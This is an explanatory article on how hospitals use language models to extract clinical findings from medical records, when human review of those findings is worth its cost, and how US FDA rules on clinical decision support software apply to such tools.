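# Human review of clinical findings extracted by language models before they are used in patient outreach or care

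## How language models turn medical records into findings

Some hospitals use large language models, programs that can process a document and answer questions about it in ordinary language, to search medical records for facts that someone should act on. For example, a patient may be overdue for a lung scan, or a doctor may have mentioned once in a letter that the patient's mother had bowel cancer. A *finding* is a statement about one patient that a language model has drawn from the medical record. Models make mistakes, so the common safeguard is a *reviewer*, a person who accepts, corrects or rejects a finding before anyone uses it. A *confirmed finding* is one that a reviewer has checked against the record and accepted.

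*Chart abstraction* means reading a medical record and entering chosen facts from it into defined fields, such as smoking status, date of diagnosis or size of the largest nodule. Medical students and research coordinators have long done much of this work. In *semiautomated abstraction*, a model proposes the values and people check some or all of them.

### Why hospitals hand part of the reading to a model

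Part of a medical record consists of coded fields that a computer can count, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory values, and the rest is prose. Papers in this area often start by claiming that most of what matters is in the prose, as Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) do in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, and many authors put the unstructured share at 80%. Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity* that this figure is based on business data. They measured the overlap between codes and notes directly in the records of 1.8 million Dutch primary care patients. Their software picked clinical concepts out of the notes and looked for a code of similar meaning in the same patient's record. Only 13% of the concepts in the text had a matching code, while 42% of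 the coded concepts had a match in the text. The overlap was larger for medical conditions (36% and 75%). Because this method counts a passing headache the same as a tumour, it cannot show how much clinically important information the codes leave out.

Free text often contains findings that are missing from codes and other structured fields. In *Using large language models to identify prediagnostic clinical features of ovarian cancer*, codes showed bloating in 10.3% of the 136 women with the disease, and free text showed it in 51.5%. In *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*, codes captured the social circumstances of 2.8% of the 1,646 patients, while people reading the notes found something relevant for 98.5%. In *Decoding Complications*, Asperger, Weller and colleagues (2026) counted 7,546 instances in the German Stroke Registry's free-text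 entries of complications that had no field in the registry, most often pneumonia. However, abdominal mass appeared more often in codes than in notes among the women with ovarian cancer, so searching only the notes will also miss people.

Reading medical records by hand is slow. Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* that human reviewers needed 12 to 14 hours to extract pain and improvement scores from the notes of 26 patients, or about half an hour per patient.

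On average, 19.9% of radiology reports recommend follow-up, according to *Identifying Imaging Follow-Up in Radiology Reports* (2025). The clinician who ordered the scan is typically responsible for arranging the follow-up, and radiology departments usually do not track whether it happens. Clinicians overlook the recommendation or forget it while treating something more urgent. In *Resource Utilization and Timeliness of Care*, 63.3% of 23,789 adults with an incidental lung nodule (one found by chance on a scan) had follow-up imaging. A large hospital system produces millions of radiology reports a year, so *Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up* (2025) describes reviewing them all manually as infeasible.

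Before language models, hospitals extracted findings with software that mostly matched keywords and text patterns. Such rules work where everyone writes to the same template. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* that they work poorly with negation, uncertainty, time and statements that depend on another paragraph. For example, a search for "nodule" also returns "no nodule" and "the nodule seen in 2019 has resolved". A language model can usually distinguish these from a current nodule without a separate rule for each phrasing.

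### One record, from note to finding

Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) describe the whole path of a record in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*. They rebuilt part of a Mount Sinai database of patients with inflammatory bowel disease, which doctors monitor because it can lead to bowel cancer. The median patient had 269 notes and the median note was about 1,500 characters long, which comes to roughly 400,000 characters per patient, about the length of a novel.

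Their software first drops notes whose titles mark them as irrelevant, then passes the rest to the model in pieces. The model receives each piece with general instructions, the patient's age and sex, and a definition and the permitted values for every item to extract. When the model finds a value, it returns the value, the note's number and the supporting passage. The reviewer sees this passage, called the *source quote*, as evidence for the finding. Because the model processes the pieces separately, it may return "non-smoker" for one and "current smoker" for a later one. Rules that the team wrote beforehand merge these answers into a single value. A second pass covers questions that apply only after certain answers, such as the type of cancer treatment for a patient who has had cancer. The clinician then sees the proposed value beside a timeline of notes, opens the relevant note with a click,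 and keeps or corrects the value.

Four clinicians in training worked both by hand and with the model's proposals. With the proposals, their median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6, and their answers matched the *reference standard* more often (89% compared with 68%). A reference standard is the set of human-made answers that researchers use to score the model's answers. It can also contain errors, since independent raters in this study agreed with each other only 70% of the time.

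The tool that Schwartz and colleagues used saved much more time, cutting the work from thirty minutes per patient to two or three. But that time includes only a few seconds of human oversight per case, whereas the Mount Sinai clinicians reviewed every value. The tasks also differed, so the two savings are not directly comparable. A hospital that reads of a tenfold gain in speed should still ask how much checking the figure includes.

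At Mount Sinai, the model returned nothing for family history of cancer, even though the reference standard contained values for it. The model may have missed this information because the relevant remarks were scattered across several notes. Reviewers can't catch such omissions by checking source quotes, because the quotes only cover what the model found.

### What an error touches

A wrong finding can be a nuisance or a danger, depending on how it is used. In a research database or a registry (a standing collection of data on patients with one condition or treatment), it changes one row of a table, and no patient hears about it. Schwartz and colleagues, for instance, made no clinical decisions from their extracted scores. A few scattered errors barely change an average, though errors in the same direction can produce a false result.

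When extracted findings are used in patient outreach, errors can affect patients directly. *The FIND Program* describes a hospital scheme in which nurses track chance findings on scans. When follow-up imaging is four weeks overdue, the patient's doctor gets a reminder. At eight weeks, the doctor gets another and the patient gets a letter. If the finding behind such a letter is false, a patient who had the scan last month might get an alarming letter and call the clinic. If the search misses a patient, no letter is sent, and the patient gets only whatever follow-up the ordinary system provides.

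When findings inform treatment decisions, an error can change what doctors do to the patient. The closest real case is a program at Assuta Medical Centers in Israel, described in *Natural Language Processing-Assisted Incidental Pulmonary Nodule Evaluation Program* (Shenholz, Hod and colleagues, 2026). Its software uses fixed text patterns, not a language model, to search chest CT reports for a phrase that suggests a suspicious nodule together with a phrase that recommends further investigation. A thoracic oncologist then looks at the images, specialists decide on the work-up at a weekly meeting, and a nurse coordinates contact with the patient and the referring doctor. The team set the software to miss few nodules, accepting more false alarms, because a physician would look at the images anyway.

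A finding extracted for one use can end up in another without anyone deciding that it should. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026) worked with seven cancer research teams, some of whose members already hoped to annotate patients as they came in for care. An empty field for family history of cancer is one missing value in a research table, but if a clinic later uses that table to decide who needs a colonoscopy sooner, a patient may wait too long because of it.

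### What a reviewer may have to decide

A reviewer asked to check a finding might check whether it is in the record, whether it is true of the patient now, or whether anyone should act on it. The hospital needs to specify which, because these questions call for different evidence and often different reviewers.

Reviewers can most easily check whether a statement is in the record, because the source quote usually shows this. Models seem to rarely invent statements outright in this kind of task, and Sivaraman and colleagues saw no invented statements in their seven projects. They more often saw models use a real passage from the wrong part of the record. One pathology report gave two conflicting values, one in its diagnostic section and one in its summary of the patient's history, and the researcher trusted only the diagnostic section.

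A model can reproduce a note accurately and still be wrong about the patient, because the note is wrong. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, compared copied text in 173 notes by junior doctors in an intensive care unit with drug charts, orders and scan reports. They found at least one error in 86% of the notes. Most errors were omissions, but 11% were statements that had once been true. One note recorded that doctors were stopping a heart drug that they had since restarted. The study covered one unit, one person checked the notes, and intensive care patients change by the hour, so the error rate will not carry over to an outpatient clinic. But copying will leave outdated statements in outpatient notes too. For example, "six months ago" becomes false once a colleague copies it into a later note.

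Extracted findings can be outdated or incomplete even when every note is correct. A patient diagnosed with stage 2 cancer may now have stage 4 disease, and the record contains both stages. Cancer stage was among the hardest items for Sivaraman and colleagues to extract, though one of their clinicians had expected it to be easy. If a lung scan took place at another hospital, the local record may not mention it, and the patient looks overdue. The source quote doesn't help in such a case, so the reviewer has to check later notes and outside records, or ask.

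Whether anyone should act on a finding is a clinical judgment. *Analysis of Radiology Report Recommendation Characteristics and Rate of Recommended Action Performance* gives a workable rule for radiology recommendations.

The *Analysis of Radiology Report Recommendation Characteristics* treats a recommendation as closed if someone carried it out, if the referring physician documented disagreement with it, or if the patient died or refused. A cancelled or missed appointment leaves it open. Some recommendations are conditional, such as a repeat scan only if the patient smokes, and the standard decision rules for incidental findings include little about a patient's other illnesses. A missing scan therefore doesn't prove neglect. In the nationwide study *Pulmonary nodules in Denmark*, more than 30% of patients had no follow-up chest CT within a year of the nodule diagnosis. Among patients still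 alive and free of cancer about a year later, those without a scan had a lung cancer risk below 1%. Some of their doctors had presumably judged the risk correctly.

### An invented example: 20,000 chest CT reports

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to search 20,000 chest CT reports, one per patient, for people whose lung nodule follow-up is overdue. The numbers here are invented. A follow-up is overdue if the report recommended another scan, the due date has passed, no hospital has done the scan, and nobody has documented a reason to skip it. The CT report can establish only the recommendation and the due date, so the model also needs each patient's later records.

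A record is *flagged* if the model marks the finding sought as present, and *unflagged* if it does not. Suppose that 1,000 patients are actually overdue, and that the model flags 90% of their records and leaves unflagged 95% of the records of patients who are not overdue.

| | Truly overdue | Not overdue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 correct flags | 950 false positives | 1,850 |
| Unflagged | 100 missed cases | 18,050 correct negatives | 18,150 |
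| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

A *false positive* is a flagged record in which the finding is not present. A *false negative*, or missed case, is an unflagged record in which the finding is present. The usual measures of accuracy all use counts of these errors.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all searched records in which the finding is present | 1,000 / 20,000 = 5% |
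| Sensitivity | Share of records with the finding that the model flags | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| Specificity | Share of records without the finding that the model leaves unflagged | 18,050 / 19,000 = 95% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged records in which the finding is present | 900 / 1,850 = 49% |

More than half of the flags are wrong, which surprises people who have just heard "90%" and "95%". The reason is that patients who are not overdue outnumber those who are by nineteen to one, so a 5% error rate among them produces more flags than the model's successes do. In general

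positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

Prevalence can affect the positive predictive value more than the quality of the model does. Suppose the hospital works through its backlog and runs the same search a year later on another 20,000 reports, of which only 200 belong to overdue patients. The model produces 180 correct flags and 990 false positives, so the positive predictive value drops to 15%, even though the model performs as well as before.

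Overall accuracy, the share of all records the model classifies correctly, is of little use here. In the original example, the model's accuracy is 94.75%, but a program that flagged nobody would score 95%.

The search saves labour. At an assumed one minute per record, reviewers would need about 333 hours to read all 20,000 records, but only about 31 to read the 1,850 flagged ones. If they check each flag properly, they remove the 950 false positives before any letter goes out. Reviewers affected by *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would let some of them through. Reviewers won't find the 100 missed cases, because these are among the 18,150 unflagged records, which they never open.

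## Deciding how much review a use needs

The search of 20,000 chest CT reports produced 950 false positives and missed 100 cases. The amount of staff time the hospital should spend finding these errors depends on how each type affects patients and how long each check takes.

### Harm from false positives

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a healthy man in his twenties in London received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. Around the time he went to hospital with tonsillitis, an AI tool at his GP practice had written a summary for his record that listed type 2 diabetes, several drugs with doses, and probable angina. According to an NHS representative, a member of staff spotted the mistake but got distracted and saved the original summary instead of the corrected one. The invitation presumably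 came from that entry. A nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test the day after he received the letter, so the error caused him little more than an evening's worry. Someone who knew less about their own health might have accepted the diagnosis, and a doctor who later opened the record might have relied on the entry or copied it into another note.

The alarm can be much worse. In December 2022 a practice in Doncaster meant to text its patients Christmas wishes and instead told them that they had "aggressive lung cancer with metastases". AI was not involved. According to the BBC's *Doncaster surgery sends cancer text instead of festive message*, one woman who was waiting for test results broke down when she read the message.

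*Distress and its influencing factors among Chinese patients with incidental pulmonary nodules* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports moderate distress on average among 163 outpatients who completed questionnaires. These patients did have nodules, so the result shows how news of a nodule affects people, but not how long the alarm lasts after a clinic withdraws the news. The way staff break the news also matters. Some patients assume a nodule is cancer. In the trial reported in *Effects of nurse-led shared decision-making support based on a decision aid*, patients who talked through their options with a nurse were less distressed than the control group.

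A patient wrongly listed as overdue for a lung scan may get a scan they don't need. A chest CT delivers about 3.5 millisieverts, roughly a year's worth of natural radiation, according to Marty, Kerber and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Relevance and Follow-Up of Incidental CT Imaging Findings for COVID-19 Diagnosis*. More scanning can also lead to more invasive tests. In *Resource Utilization and Timeliness of Care*, which covered nodules of 9 mm or more, about half of the needle biopsies through the chest wall, two thirds of the bronchoscopies (examinations of the airways with a flexible tube) and a fifth of the chest operations were in patients who turned out not to have lung cancer. These shares overstate the risk to a wrongly listed patient, because the patients in the study had real nodules of a worrying size and a doctor had looked at each one before ordering the procedure. Invasive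 procedures can also be useful in patients who don't have cancer. Wayne, Prescott and Arenberg (2022), in *Prevalence and consequences of non-adherence to an evidence-based approach*, counted 21 invasive procedures for benign disease among 314 patients, and 13 of those procedures led to a diagnosis of infection or sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease.

Needless contacts also take up staff time. *Evaluating a Large-Scale Multi-Center Outreach Program for Appointment Booking and Patient Engagement* (Abou Leila and Albanna, 2026) describes a call centre that made 548,089 calls in seven months, using lists drawn from the hospital's records and scheduling systems. Only 12.1% of the calls led to a new appointment, and in another 16.6% the patient already had one. In 591 calls, staff learned that the patient had died. A model that adds false positives to such a list adds more needless calls.

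### Harm from missed cases

Often nobody notices a missed case. Digital Health News' *More than 5,000 vital NHS screenings missed due to IT oversight* describes a failure in England that was discovered only after a few patients told their GP that they had not been invited for screening. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS patient screening invitations* (2025) attributes the failure to missing or incorrect data when patients registered with a new practice. Those patients could complain because the screening ages are public, but someone with an incidental lung nodule may not know it exists.

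There is little evidence on the harm of late follow-up. The best natural experiment comes from the COVID-19 lockdowns, which forced a London screening study to postpone scans due three months after the first one. Creamer, Horst and colleagues (2023) compared the cancers that doctors found after these scans in *Stage at Diagnosis Following Delay to Interval Scans for Indeterminate Nodules*. When the scan took place roughly on time, 8 of 59 cancers were beyond stage I. When it took place four to six months after the first, 2 of 22 were, and after more than six months, 3 of 6 were. This suggests that long delays do harm, but six cancers are too few to show how much.

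Wayne and Arenberg's team found late cancer diagnoses in 5 of the 69 patients whose care departed from guidelines, and in none of the other 245. Most departures involved a missing follow-up scan. However, the team counted a diagnosis as late if it came more than three months after the patient's estimated cancer risk passed 15%, and the guidelines call for prompt investigation at that risk. A late diagnosis was therefore almost certain to count as a departure.

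*Receipt of Recommended Follow-up Care After a Positive Lung Cancer Screening Examination* cites an analysis in which patients with larger stage I tumours survived less well if they had surgery three to four months after diagnosis instead of within one month. The analysis found no significant difference for the smallest tumours.

Most missed patients will come to no harm because most nodules are benign. *Pulmonary nodules in Denmark* found a cancer risk of 0.4% over 11 months among patients without a follow-up scan, compared with 1.4% among scanned patients, whose doctors were probably more worried about them. Marty and colleagues similarly graded 63 of 94 incidental findings of all kinds as harmless and 10 as likely to cause permanent impairment. Clinicians had not pursued the recommended follow-up in 45 of the 94. A hospital should therefore count the harm of a missed case as an average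 over many patients who are unharmed and a few who may lose years of life.

### A rule for deciding

Let *p* be the probability that a finding is correct, for example that a patient is overdue. The hospital can contact the patient without review, do nothing, or have someone review the record and contact the patient only if the finding is correct. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the expected harms are as follows.

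| Choice | Expected harm per record |
|---|---|
| Act without review | (1 − p) × harm of a false positive |
| Do nothing | p × harm of a missed case |
| Review first | R, the cost of the review |

The hospital should choose the option with the smallest expected harm. Review is therefore worth it when R is smaller than both of the other amounts, which is the case when

R / (harm of a missed case) < p < 1 − R / (harm of a false positive).

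Review is worth the time only within this range, because a finding below it is too unlikely to pursue and a finding above it is too likely to need checking.

The rule combines two older ones. In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives this threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. In patient outreach, B is what a missed patient loses and H is the harm of a needless contact. The option of handing a case to a person comes from Chow's rule of 1970, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out. Under that rule, a program leaves a case undecided if its probability lies between c and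 1 − c, where c is the penalty for leaving it undecided and either kind of error has a penalty of 1. Setting both harms to 1 in the formula above gives the same range.

For the lung nodule search, suppose a needless contact does 1 unit of harm, missing a patient does 20 units on average, and the burden of each review is equivalent to 0.1 units.

| | Flagged records (1,850) | Unflagged records (18,150) |
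|---|---|---|
| Probability that the patient is overdue | 0.486 | 0.0055 |
| Contact without review | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Do nothing | 9.7 | 0.11 |
| Review first | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Reviewing the flagged records is clearly the best option. Contacting all 1,850 patients without review would do 950 units of harm, while the burden of reviewing their records is 185 units. If the hospital couldn't review any of the records, it should still contact all the patients, because ignoring them would do 18,000 units of harm.

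Reviewing the unflagged records is only just worthwhile. Leaving them all unread gives a total loss of 2,000 units, compared with 1,815 for reading them all. Reviewers would find about one missed patient per 180 records, or three hours of work at a minute per record. These figures assume that a missed patient counts as 20 units of harm, and review stops being worthwhile below about 18. At 10, the loss from leaving a record unread is only 0.055 units, so the hospital should not review these records.

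Small changes in the model's performance can also reverse the result. With a sensitivity of 92% instead of 90%, the model would miss 80 patients, the loss from doing nothing would be 0.09 per record, and review would no longer be worthwhile. In the second year's search, where only 200 of 20,000 patients are overdue, the loss from doing nothing is 0.02 per record.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which never happens in practice, and that the costs of errors are usually unknown too. But the hospital only needs to know whether *p* falls inside the range. With these weights the range runs from 0.5% to 90%, so the decision for flagged records is the same whether the true figure is 40% or 60%. The objection matters more for the unflagged records, whose 0.55% is close to the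 boundary. For those, the hospital needs a good estimate of how many patients the model misses, which it can get by reviewing a random sample of unflagged records.

The hospital can also split the unflagged records into groups. Suppose that 3,000 of the 18,150 reports mention a nodule and that these include 80 of the 100 missed patients. In this group *p* is 2.7% and the expected loss from doing nothing is 0.53 per record, so review is well worth it. Review isn't worth it for the other 15,150 records, where *p* is 0.13% and the expected loss is 0.03. Reading only the 3,000 would take 50 hours instead of about 300 and would find most of the missed patients.

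Reviewers make mistakes, so review is less valuable than the table suggests. Imperfect medical tests pose the same problem. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how Pauker and Kassirer used a test's accuracy to calculate two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should not test below the lower threshold and should treat without testing above the higher one. A less accurate test narrows the range in which testing is worthwhile, and a less accurate reviewer likewise narrows the range in which review is worthwhile.

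### Who should set the weights

A hospital can measure *p* and time its reviewers, but how many needless letters are worth sending to reach one overdue patient is a value judgment that no measurement can settle. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, treatment thresholds vary with how individual clinicians and informed patients weigh risks and benefits, and researchers have not agreed on the best way to determine them. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tests a method that asks clinicians to intuitively weigh the harm of false positives against that of false negatives.

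A hospital could do something similar by asking a small group how many needless contacts they would accept to reach one more patient who is truly overdue. The group should include clinicians who will see the patients, people who have been patients themselves, and the manager responsible for the reviewers' time. The team that built or bought the software should supply the error rates but not choose the weights, since it has an interest in the system looking cheap to run. It also helps to set the weights before anyone calculates the workload, because it's tempting to give less weight to the harm of missing a patient after learning that the review would take 300 hours.

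The group should then check what its weight implies. Suppose it counts one missed patient as 20 needless contacts, and that contact would prevent the harm in every case of cancer. About 10% of the patients in *Resource Utilization and Timeliness of Care* had lung cancer. If the missed patients had a similar risk, one late cancer diagnosis would be as bad as 200 needless contacts. If their risk were closer to the 0.4% among the unscanned Danish patients, it would be as bad as 5,000. A group that finds 200 too low or 5,000 too high should change the weight.

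*p* covers only whether the patient is overdue, so the chance of cancer belongs in the harm of a missed case. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against using the same outcome both to define the probability and to value the consequences, because this counts the outcome twice.

An average weight can also fail to reflect differences between patients. In the call centre program, patients of the main hospital were more likely than those of the satellite clinics to already have follow-up arranged. Being left off the list therefore probably harms satellite patients more, so the hospital could reasonably review more of their records.

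### Four uses compared

The same model output can need very different amounts of review depending on how the hospital uses it. The weights in this table are invented and use the same scale as before, where a needless contact about a lung nodule counts as 1.

| Use | Harm of a false positive | Harm of a missed case | Cost of review | Review is best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening reminder | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | never |
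| Letter naming a suspected diagnosis | 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 2.5% to 97.5% |
| Genetic-testing invitation | 3 | 20 | 0.3 | 1.5% to 90% |
| Change of medication | 100 | 50 | 2 | 4% to 98% |

A reminder that a mammogram is due does little harm to someone who has just had one, especially if it includes a note to ignore it in that case. Failing to send one reminder also does little harm on average, because few people act on them. Abou Leila and Albanna report that about 5% of calls about breast screening led to a booking, compared with 26% of calls about abnormal results. With these weights, the burden of checking a record equals the harm of the mistake it could prevent, so the hospital should send reminders without individual review to any group in which more than about 9% are actually due. Law or professional guidance may still require a check.

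Someone should still review the batch before it goes out. The calculation treats errors as scattered, but a wrong template or a faulty list can affect thousands of people at once, as the Doncaster text did. In about an hour, an administrator can check the whole batch, removing patients who have died, had a recent scan or no longer need screening, and send a test message first. Nobody needs to read the unflagged records one by one, but comparing the list of registered patients with the list of those invited would catch failures like the one in England.

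*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* points out that decision thresholds also apply to telling a patient about a disease, even when no treatment follows. With a weight of 20 for a false diagnosis, the hospital could send a letter naming a suspected diagnosis without review only if more than 97.5% of the findings were correct. A clinician qualified to make the diagnosis or rule it out should do the review, checking that the evidence belongs to this patient, that no later test or specialist has ruled the disease out, and that the patient doesn't already know. "Query emphysema" in a referral letter is not a diagnosis, even though a source quote containing those words may look like good evidence.

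If *p* were 0.55%, as in the lung nodule example, it would not be worth having a clinician read every unflagged record here, because the expected harm of leaving a record unread would be 0.11 and a review would cost 0.5. Review would roughly break even if a trained abstractor could do the first reading at a cost of 0.1 and pass on only the doubtful records. The hospital can also reduce the harm of a false positive by sending a letter that asks the patient to call the clinic but doesn't name a disease, although a vague letter can be frightening too.

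For genetic-testing invitations based on family history, missed cases are the bigger problem, as at Mount Sinai, where the model found no family history of cancer. Suppose that 1,000 of 20,000 patients qualify for an invitation, and that the model finds half of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The unflagged records then include 500 people who qualify, so *p* is 2.7%. Doing nothing costs 0.54 per record and a review costs 0.3, so the unflagged records need review. If the model finds nobody who qualifies, *p* rises to 5%.

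The reviewer should be a genetic counsellor or a nurse trained in taking family histories. They should check which relative had which cancer, at what age and on which side of the family, and whether the patient or a relative has had a genetic test. "Mother had cancer" isn't enough to decide on an invitation. Many unflagged records won't contain this information, so rereading them won't help. A short patient questionnaire would probably find more people to invite than another search of the notes, and might cost less than reading their records.

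A change of medication needs the most careful review, because a mistake can injure a patient directly. Hart and Bergamaschi (2026), in *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, call for human verification of everything their system extracts, particularly fields that affect treatment. They tested seven models on 90 real breast cancer pathology reports. The models missed or got wrong 12% to 38% of the fields, although they had scored 94% to 99% on artificial test cases. For the few fields that decide a treatment, the reviewer should therefore read the report itself and not just the values the model returned.

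The prescriber should make the final decision, with a pharmacist's help where other medicines or kidney function complicate it. Confirming that the finding is in the record is not enough, because the record can be wrong. The Independent's *Error means 55,000 patients require diabetes retests after potential misdiagnoses* (2025) reports that some patients in England had been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes and given medicines they didn't need because laboratory machines had produced wrong results. A reviewer who only compared the finding with the record would have confirmed those diagnoses. Before starting a long-term drug, the prescriber should therefore look for a second piece of evidence, such as a repeat test.

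A correct finding doesn't determine the treatment by itself. Suppose a model finds that a patient once had a blood clot, and a prescriber must decide whether to continue a blood thinner. By the formula in Djulbegovic and colleagues' article, the drug is worth taking if the risk of another clot without it is greater than the drug's risk of harm divided by the share of clots it prevents. If the drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, the threshold is 2.5% for a patient who considers a bleed as bad as a clot, and 5% for one who considers a bleed twice as bad. The record seldom contains this preference, so the prescriber needs to ask the patient.

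The case for review is just as strong if the model also proposes the action. *GPT-4o for Automated Determination of Follow-up Examinations Based on Radiology Reports* cites a study of 1,009 chest CT reports in which two models recommended nodule follow-up. Their recommendations followed guidelines more than 92% of the time, and up to 3.5% were harmful. If a model did equally well at proposing drug changes, the expected loss from acting on its proposals without review would be up to 3.5 units per patient at a weight of 100, compared with 2 units for a review.

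Whether unflagged records need review for medication depends on who would review them and how long it would take. At a *p* of 0.55%, skipping review has an expected loss of 0.28 units per record, which is too small to justify 2 units of a prescriber's time but large enough to justify a quick check that takes 0.1. A computer can do much of this check from the coded fields. For example, it can list everyone who takes a given drug and has poor kidney function, and a pharmacist can then review the records on that list that the model didn't flag.

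## What laws and professional guidance require

The law may require a check even for findings that a hospital would otherwise use unreviewed, such as those used to send the mammogram reminders. Some rules apply to the company that makes the software, others to the hospital or clinician who uses it. None of them expressly requires anyone to read the records that the software did not flag, so a hospital could comply with all of them and still miss the 100 patients in the lung nodule example.

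### When a search tool counts as a medical device in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Makers of many devices need the FDA's clearance or approval before they can sell them. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some clinical decision support software, which helps people decide about a patient's care. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that such software must meet to stay outside the definition of a device:

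- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

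The requirement for independent review matters most here. It obliges the maker of exempt software to make a proper check possible, but it doesn't oblige the hospital that buys the software to carry one out.

To meet this requirement, the FDA recommends that makers state the software's purpose and its intended users and patients. They should also identify the information it uses and describe in plain language how they developed and tested it. The output should show the professional relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or corrupted data. Makers can take another approach if it allows the same independent review. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) records a public briefing at which an official confirmed that software built on a large language model can qualify. He added that the FDA has no specific recommendations on the usability tests that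 would demonstrate this.

For the lung nodule search, the professional therefore needs to see not only the source quote but also the due date, which later records the model searched, and whether it had access to scans from other hospitals.

One of the FDA's examples closely resembles software that searches CT reports. The software in the example reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options for a professional. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the professional has enough time to consider the options. The FDA still classes it as a device because the maker doesn't adequately disclose what information it takes from the record, how independent the development and validation data were, or which variables led to the recommendation. A hospital buying software to search CT reports could ask its vendor about these three points.

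### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The four criteria are set by statute and have not changed, but the FDA now applies them more leniently. Software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options still fails the criterion on supporting a professional, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This covers, for example, software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a professional to consider. Such software is still legally a device, so its maker depends on a policy that the FDA could withdraw.

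The FDA also stopped counting urgency against software under the criterion on recommendations, and now considers it only under the criterion on independent review. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision still fails that criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, as is software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, although the official at the briefing said that not every prediction within 24 hours fails. Use in intensive care does not by itself make software a device.

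The FDA's reason for this rule is automation bias, which it expects to be worse when people must act quickly. Automation bias includes failing to act because the software didn't prompt it, as could happen with an unflagged patient. The hospital usually has days to check the record when a nodule scan is overdue, so the rule on urgency shouldn't be a problem for the lung nodule search.

The FDA considers software that advises patients directly to be a device, because the decision-support exemption covers only software that supports professionals. A company whose model sends its own advice to patients can't rely on that exemption. The guidance adds little about such software beyond referring makers to the FDA's older policies, under which the agency doesn't enforce device requirements for some functions.

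### Whether a list of patients to call is a recommendation

The list of overdue patients is probably a recommendation. The FDA gives examples of software that is exempt if it allows independent review. One reminds a professional to order a blood test for a diabetic patient, based on the diagnosis and the date of the last test, and the lung nodule search works in much the same way. Another reads a radiologist's report of low bone density and small fractures and suggests follow-up options. The FDA counts a radiology report as medical information, so the model can read CT reports without failing the criterion on images, but it would fail if it analysed the scans themselves.

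The FDA doesn't treat software that only displays or prints medical information as decision support. The model goes well beyond displaying the radiologist's recommendation, because it also determines whether the scan is overdue and whether a later note gives a good reason to skip it.

The wording of the list may matter too. "Consider whether this patient still needs a scan" leaves the decision to the professional, while "book a chest CT" is closer to a directive. The FDA's leniency towards single recommendations might not cover the directive, because another scan isn't always the only appropriate option. The patient may have refused it or be too ill to benefit.

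The exemption also depends on who reviews the findings. The FDA defines a health care professional as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other authority to provide health care. Nurses, pharmacists and technologists qualify, but an appointment clerk normally doesn't. If a nurse confirms each finding and a clerk then books the scan, the software is supporting the nurse. If the clerk calls patients straight from the model's list, no professional reviews the basis for the recommendation, and software intended for that use appears to fall outside the exemption.

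The guidance contains no example with a clerk, so this is an inference. Someone has to decide which patients need an appointment, even if the hospital argues that the clerk only books them. It is also unclear how the criteria apply if the vendor intends the software for nurses but the hospital gives it to clerks, because the criteria concern the intended use. Using a trained abstractor for first readings, as suggested earlier, raises the same difficulty unless the abstractor holds a clinical licence. The simplest solution is to have a nurse or another qualified professional make the final check.

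The FDA also gives examples similar to the other uses compared earlier. Its list of potentially exempt software includes reminders to professionals about breast screening, and software that uses family history to suggest more frequent mammograms. The FDA treats software that suggests a single diagnosis leniently only if the alternatives are highly improbable and a professional finalises the diagnosis. Software can warn of drug interactions without being a device, but software that assesses the likelihood of poisoning by digoxin, a heart drug, and indicates an antidote is a device because the decision is urgent.

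The FDA may later regulate language models differently. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper with a possible framework for assessing risk. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the risk would depend on what the software does, from providing information to acting autonomously, and on the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The first factor would distinguish a model that lists patients for a nurse from one that orders their scans. The second resembles the harm weights in the previous section.

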